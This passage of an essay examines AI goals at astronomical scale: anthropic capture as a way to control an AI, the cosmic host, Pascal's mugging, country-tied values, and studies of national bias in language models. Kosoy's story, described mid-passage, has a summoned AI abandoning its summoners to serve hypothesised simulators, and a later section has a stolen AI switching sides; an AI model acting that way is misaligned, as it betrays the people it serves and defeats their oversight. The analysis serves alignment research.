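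The influence could also disappear if everyone understood the argument. People who distrusted the universal prior wouldn't use it for important decisions, so nobody in another universe would gain by corrupting it.

### Behaving to suit a simulator

Simulators could also influence an AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an AI might suspect it was in a simulation and behave in ways its simulators would reward. He called this anthropic capture and considered it as a way to control an AI, since the AI might restrain itself even if no simulator existed.

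Suppose an AI could seize 20 billion galaxies if its world is real. If the world is a simulation, the simulators will stop the attempt and the AI will get nothing. If it behaves well, it will get one galaxy either way. A linear AI will behave well only if it is almost certain that it is in a simulation. But a bounded AI with k = 0.01 galaxies gets about 99% of its possible utility from one galaxy, so it will behave well if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about 1%.

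A linear AI might respond to a larger reward. If it thought there was a 10% chance that it was in a simulation, it would need to expect about 180 billion galaxies' worth of paperclips from the simulators. People in a much richer universe might find this easy to provide, especially if the AI counted simulated paperclips. If it counted only physical ones and expected the simulators to make none, its behaviour in a simulation would not affect its utility. It would then ignore that possibility and act as if its world were real, however much it doubted this.

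An AI that wanted high sensor readings would be easier to influence, because simulators could give it any reading they liked.

The AI would also have to guess what its simulators wanted. *Our Reality* proposes that a paperclip maximiser is probably simulating us to learn what kinds of rival superintelligence it might meet in space. There is little evidence for this, but the possibility is a problem for controlling an AI through anthropic capture, because a simulator that wanted to know how rivals naturally behave would have no obvious reason to reward restraint.

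Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's essay, thinks any sufficiently powerful AI could be vulnerable to similar influence if it favours simple explanations of its own observations. In her story, seven wizards summon a godlike being that wants to help whoever summoned it. The being asks why it finds itself being this particular creature, and calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate its point of view to convince it that they are its true summoners. It reaches that conclusion and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

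Another researcher objected that people's motives usually attach to particular individuals. A being that wanted to help the chief wizard would keep helping him regardless of what it believed about simulators, while those beliefs could change whom a being helped if it wanted to help "my summoner". Kosoy replied that enough evidence might change even how a person treats the people they love. We let surgeons cut people open for their own good, and someone might do stranger things if they were sure that simulators would reward everyone involved. The objection is still useful to designers because it suggests specifying the people an AI should serve in such a way that no discovery about its origins could change who they are.

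### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) extends the idea to powerful agents of any kind. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever entity or group's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could include simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because an infinite universe, a multiverse or a simulation would each be enough.

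The host may have developed norms, perhaps because its members came to want similar things as they advanced, or because they coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Bostrom argues that we would have reasons to respect such norms and to build a superintelligence that respects them. Some of these reasons are moral. For example, if everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Bostrom acknowledges that moral reasons would influence an AI only if it had moral motives.

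Other reasons are prudential and depend on the agent's goals. The host might decide how to treat places it controls based on how it expects an AI here to behave. This gives the AI a reason to comply only if it cares about those places. A host that offered to make paperclips in its own galaxies could not influence an agent that counted only paperclips in ours. But if the host might one day arrive here, or is already running our universe as a simulation, even an agent that cares only about what happens here could gain or lose from the host's decisions.

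Bostrom suspects that the host would care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what its goals aim at. How cooperative the AI is could depend on its decision theory and on how far a modest amount of resources would satisfy it. He thinks human values are easy to satisfy with modest resources, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies.

Two AIs can have the same self-referring goal and still want different things. Suppose every superintelligence in the host wants high reward for itself. Another AI with the goal "I want high reward" would want the reward for itself and do nothing for them. They would prefer an AI that wanted *existing* superintelligences to get high reward.

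Bostrom also tentatively suggests that the host would want us to build a superintelligence and would dislike delays that greatly raised the risk that we would never build one. He reasons that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out cosmic norms and acting on them. This assumes that it would want to follow them. If it didn't, the host might well prefer an empty galaxy to one full of machines that ignored everyone else's wishes.

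*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines the argument's assumptions one by one, including those about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. According to a summary of the essay, these assumptions need better support, and it is an open question whether the idea makes any testable claims. The criticism seems fair, especially of the norms that powerful agents are supposed to share. If space is infinite, such agents almost certainly exist somewhere, but it doesn't follow that they agree about anything or that we could work out what they had agreed.

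### Pascal's mugging

Several of these arguments rely on small chances of enormous payoffs, which can lead to absurd decisions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use powers from outside our universe to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. Suppose you think there is a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. If your utility is linear in happy lives, his offer is worth 10⁵⁰ lives on average, so you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can promise more lives. You might ask him to prove his powers by making a coin land heads fifty times in a row, but an agent that only suspects it is in a simulation can't count on its simulators to respond to such a request.

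Someone could object that a search for richer universes is the same mistake on a larger scale. Dai isn't sure. He allows that a solution to the mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave a simulation, but he doesn't think the two cases are similar enough to make this very likely. He wants us to reach a position where we can work out the right decision, and he says he isn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger.

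Studying the problem further is a good answer for people now, because better philosophy would be useful even if there were no richer universe to find. It is less helpful to a linear AI that already controls galaxies. However long the AI had studied the problem, there would be some tiny chance that more study would reveal a way into a universe of 10¹⁰⁰ galaxies, and the expected gain could justify using another galaxy's resources to keep thinking. A bounded agent would stop once the chance of success fell below the share of its resources that the next stage would use up, even if a mugger promised it a larger reward.

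## Values tied to one country

An agent devoted to one country might seem unlikely to search for richer universes, since a country covers only a small part of one planet. But "put our country first" can mean several things, and some of them would give an agent a reason to want every galaxy it could reach. The same is true of goals tied to any other polity, meaning a political community such as a city or a federation. Serving a country has at least four readings:

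- The agent wants the people who are citizens now to have good lives.
- The agent wants the country to flourish, including all the citizens who will ever live.
- The agent wants the country to be more powerful than its rivals.
- The agent wants the country's laws and values to apply everywhere.

### A star for every citizen

Suppose the country has a hundred million citizens, and the output of one star would fully satisfy each of them. (The arithmetic here is only an illustration, not an estimate from the literature.) The allowance is generous, because the Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as all of humanity now uses. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, the citizens need

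10⁸ / 10¹¹ = 1/1,000

of one galaxy. An agent that only wanted present citizens to have good lives would have no use for the rest, except to protect them or to become more certain that they were well.

Limiting the goal to present citizens fixes the number of people but not how much each can use, and longer lives would raise the total. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a citizen who wanted the same supply for a trillion years would need the fuel of about a hundred such stars. Together, the citizens would need a tenth of the galaxy. To live a thousand times longer than that, they would need a hundred galaxies.

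A growing population uses up space much faster. At 1% growth a year, the population would double ten times in about 700 years. It would then be 1,024 times larger, enough to fill the galaxy at one star per citizen. The Milky Way is around 100,000 light years across, so no ship could reach most of its stars in that time. Another 34 doublings would use up all 20 billion galaxies that light from Earth can still reach, about 3,100 years after the start. Long before then, the agent would have to slow the growth or give each citizen less.

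An agent that wanted as many flourishing citizens as possible would want every galaxy it could get. An agent that understood flourishing as a high *average* standard of living would have no reason to add citizens, so a thousandth of a galaxy would be enough.

The citizens' own wishes could also make the agent care about distant resources. Suppose one citizen wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and the others don't mind what happens to any stars they aren't using. An agent that only had to give everyone a pleasant life could ignore the paperclips. But if it had to carry out everyone's wishes, it would turn the rest of the galaxy into paperclips once the others had their stars. It would do this even if the citizen's wishes had only a hundred-millionth of the total weight, because nobody else's wishes would compete for those stars.

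### Simulations and other universes

The agent that serves present citizens might offer them a simulated world to live in. Bostrom estimates that a star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, so the hundred million citizens would need only a tiny fraction of one star's output. A laboratory universe would be useless to this agent because nobody could enter it.

If simulated people could be citizens, an agent that wants as many citizens as possible would fill its stars with computers. Going from one citizen per star to 10²⁵ would double the population about 83 more times. People who evolved in a laboratory universe would have no ancestors from the country, so they probably wouldn't count as citizens.

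Spreading the country's laws could mean increasing the *number* of people who live under them or the *share* of all people who do. To increase the number, the agent would settle empty galaxies and run simulated societies. An agent that wanted to increase the share could convert other civilisations to the country's laws, or destroy them, and would also have a reason to prevent anyone from making a laboratory universe, since its inhabitants would write their own laws and no one outside could impose the country's laws on them.

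An agent that wants one country's laws to apply everywhere may also care about universes it can't reach. It could try to influence them through evidential cooperation, but agents there would have to work out what it wanted. Although they might already value fair trials, they would be very unlikely to guess the details of that country's tax code.

| What the agent wants | Distant galaxies | Created domains | Universes it cannot reach |
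|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives for present citizens | Wants enough resources to support and protect them | Values simulations they live in, but not laboratory universes | No interest, unless simulators there could help or harm the citizens |
| As many flourishing citizens as possible | Values every galaxy as a home for citizens | Values simulations if simulated people can be citizens | No interest, unless similar countries there count |
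| Superiority over rivals | Wants whatever would add to its lead or help a rival | Simulates rivals to predict what they will do | No interest, unless civilisations there count as rivals |
| Its laws and values everywhere | Values every galaxy where people could live under them | Values simulated societies that follow them, but may oppose laboratory universes | Values what happens there, but has little influence |

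### Expanding to stay ahead

Rivalry can make an agent expand even if nobody has a use for the resources. Suppose two countries each have an AI whose utility is the number of galaxies its own country holds minus the number its rival holds. Each AI would take an empty galaxy nearby even if neither country had any use for it, because that would put its own country one galaxy ahead. Defence could also be a reason to take the galaxy, but these AIs would want it even if they were certain that the other side would never attack.

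An AI that valued its lead over a rival would gain as much by destroying one of the rival's galaxies as by acquiring one itself. If the rival disappeared, an AI that wanted only to be ahead could stop expanding, but one that wanted the largest possible lead would continue, since each new galaxy would still add to it.

If the two AIs cared only about the difference between what each side has, no settlement could make both better off, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. If they raced for the galaxy and split it evenly, neither would be ahead, just as if both had stayed at home.

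A settlement becomes attractive if the race also harms something both sides value, such as the safety of their citizens. Suppose that, for each side that races, this harm is as bad as falling a tenth of a galaxy behind. In each cell of the table, A's utility comes first and B's second.

| | B stays at home | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at home | 0, 0 | −1, 0.9 |
| A races | 0.9, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

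Each AI does better by racing, whatever the other does, but they would both prefer staying at home to racing each other. They could agree to leave the galaxy alone, but each would be tempted to cheat. If the other side notices cheating with probability *d* and then joins the race, a cheater expects

(1 − *d*) × 0.9 + *d* × (−0.1) = 0.9 − *d*

Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 90%. If racing did almost no harm, detection would have to be almost certain. A punishment would make the treaty much easier to keep. If a cheater also had to hand over a galaxy it already held, its lead would fall by two galaxies, and a detection rate above 30% would be enough to deter cheating.

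Inspectors would have to watch the launch sites, because news that a probe had reached a distant galaxy would come far too late to stop it. Someone would also have to enforce the punishment. Bostrom mentions two warring countries that both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to end their fighting. He notes that outsiders can sometimes help by proposing settlements that benefit every side.

Whether the AIs would prefer a tie also depends on how they value being ahead or behind. If being one galaxy behind is twice as bad for each AI as being one galaxy ahead is good, a coin toss for the galaxy is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 to each. Both would prefer a guaranteed tie, which is worth 0. But if each AI is satisfied only when its country is ahead, a tie satisfies neither, and no treaty could satisfy both.

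### Which country is "this country"?

An agent devoted to "this country" might care about one particular country on Earth or about any country with the same constitution, language and customs. Similarly, a perfect replica of the Eiffel Tower would not be the Eiffel Tower, even though it would fit any description of the tower that didn't mention its history or location.

By Bostrom's figures, computers powered by one star could run 10¹⁷ simulated copies of a country with a hundred million people. If the agent valued every country that fit the description, the original would be a negligible part of what it valued, and the agent might take the original apart to build more computers.

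A goal that identifies the country by description can also extend to other universes. If space is infinite and near-copies of the Earth recur, infinitely many countries fit the description. An agent that valued them all would care about places far outside our light cone, even though its designers had only one territory in mind.

Naming the country avoids these problems, but the agent then has to decide what counts as the same country over time. Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993, and an agent devoted to it would have had to choose between them or serve both. A colony a thousand light years away would pose a similar problem, because its votes would take a thousand years to reach the capital and it might well declare independence. If the colonists stopped counting as citizens, an agent that wanted as many citizens as possible would have a reason to prevent the colony from seceding.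 Or the agent might never send settlers anywhere too far to govern, which would keep the country small by astronomical standards.

A self-referring goal such as "my country should win" causes a different problem, because the AI might change sides if a spy stole it and ran it in a rival's data centre. An AI devoted to a named country would still want to serve that country after being stolen.

Finnveden considers whether evidential cooperation gives rivals a reason to fight less, and writes that competitions such as the one between the United States and China don't seem well described as conflicts between universe-wide value systems. If two factions both have universe-wide values, a supporter of one might give up a little influence here to work on a shared aim, because doing so would be evidence that the other faction's supporters are doing the same on a distant planet. Someone devoted to one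 named country gains nothing from events on that planet, so they don't have this reason to compromise.

Finnveden's opinions about such competitions depend mostly on which side is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and perhaps also on which is more likely to help create a society with fairly impartial values and the philosophical skill to act on them. The outcome could still matter a great deal to people with universe-wide values, because the winner's AI might decide what happens to billions of galaxies.

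### Whether to favour compatriots

People disagree about whether anyone should give their compatriots special concern. Some argue that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners because they obey the same laws, pay for the same institutions and depend on one another. Others argue against special concern because few people choose their country, and pain is as bad for a foreigner as for a compatriot.

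In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends special duties to compatriots without claiming that compatriots matter more than other people. He thinks everyone has duties to everyone else, but people fulfil them better if each state looks after particular people, just as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If no state protects someone, that person is everyone's responsibility.

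States divide the work of looking after people because each has limited knowledge and resources. A superintelligence might be able to look after everyone, so this argument gives little support to one devoted to a single country. Giving a star to each of the roughly eight billion people alive today would take about 8% of a galaxy's stars. An agent with a whole galaxy could satisfy its own country's citizens and everyone else.

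Someone could reply that Goodin leaves out the value of the relationship itself. Parents don't care for their children merely because that is an efficient way to give every child a carer. Compatriots might likewise owe each other something because of their shared history, even if an outsider could easily help them. But it is unclear whether an AI would have compatriots. It might be more like a lawyer, who favours a client because of the job rather than any earlier bond.

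Special concern also has limits. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not steal food from the neighbours' children. Such partiality could justify looking after citizens before foreigners, but not keeping other countries weak or forcing laws on them. Bostrom says that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth is like selfishness, and that insisting our own norms prevail no matter what is like arrogance. He is writing about humanity's place among much more powerful civilisations, but the comparisons seem to fit one country among many at least as well. He also accepts that a good member of a larger community might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes.

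### National partiality in language models

Researchers have found signs of national partiality in current language models, although the results depend heavily on how they ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 models. They described two outcomes, asked which the model preferred, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their method, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with a spread σ(*x*), so the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

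P = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and about 84% when the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator.

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each one:

U(N) = *a* × ln N + *b*

Mazeika and colleagues could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility to a model as one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. The researchers add that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

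The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive to small differences in utility. If *a* is 1 for two countries and their values of *b* differ by 2.3, one life in the favoured country is worth about ten (e^2.3) in the other. If a change of wording halved that difference, the rate would fall to about three.

Wording does seem to have effects this large. One reader reran the experiment with the released code and got a ratio of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also included who would die, the ratio fell to about 1.7. The model was originally asked which state of the world it would prefer, so it might have been choosing the better piece of news rather than deciding whom to save.

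Another criticism is that the original study gave the models no neutral answer to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o on every pairing of 11 countries from that study. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the question.

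Defenders of forced choice reply that it can detect indifference. For example, a model with no preference might always pick the first option, but its choices would then split evenly once the order is swapped. If a preference remains after the swap, the model probably leans one way, and its neutral answers might only show that it has learned what people consider acceptable. But a lean that appears only when the model has to choose may be very weak, and neither experiment tests how a model would act if lives depended on it.

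The task a model is doing can also change its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Between the two settings that disagreed most, the ranking of lives in different world regions changed more than the ranking in any of the other five categories of outcome.

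Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". In one model, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons between settings, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30 tests. On subjective questions, a French, a Chinese and an American model all tended to favour poorer countries, so a developer's location doesn't fully determine which countries its model prefers.

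The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a 2026 website, applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The models choose which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good, and whose growing influence they would welcome more. These questions bear more directly on national rivalry than questions about saving lives do. The models give a brief reason before choosing, but they still have no neutral option. The dashboard also drops refusals, so if a model usually declined to choose, its ranking would depend on the few answers it gave.

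Studies of political opinions disagree about whether models favour their developer's country. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 questions about international affairs to ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that each reflected the perspective of its home country. With only two models, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the country or from something else about the companies. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each claim together with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would not look biased. The developer's country, the language of the question and the topic mattered about equally. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when questioned in Mandarin.

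A model's willingness to help different people may be better evidence of partiality than its opinions. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. It swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected, then compared how often the models refused. When the user wanted to benefit by taking power from someone, the odds of refusal were 16% lower if the person losing power was American than if the user was. When the user only wanted someone else to lose power, the odds were 21% lower. But the models slightly favoured Americans who wanted to gain power at nobody's expense.

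Martorell and colleagues found the same pattern in American and Chinese models, with no sign that either group favoured its own country. They also detected no national bias in requests that models often refuse but that shift no power. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points when they compared requests that pitted the American side against the Chinese side. They switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may not show whom a model would help with reasoning switched on.
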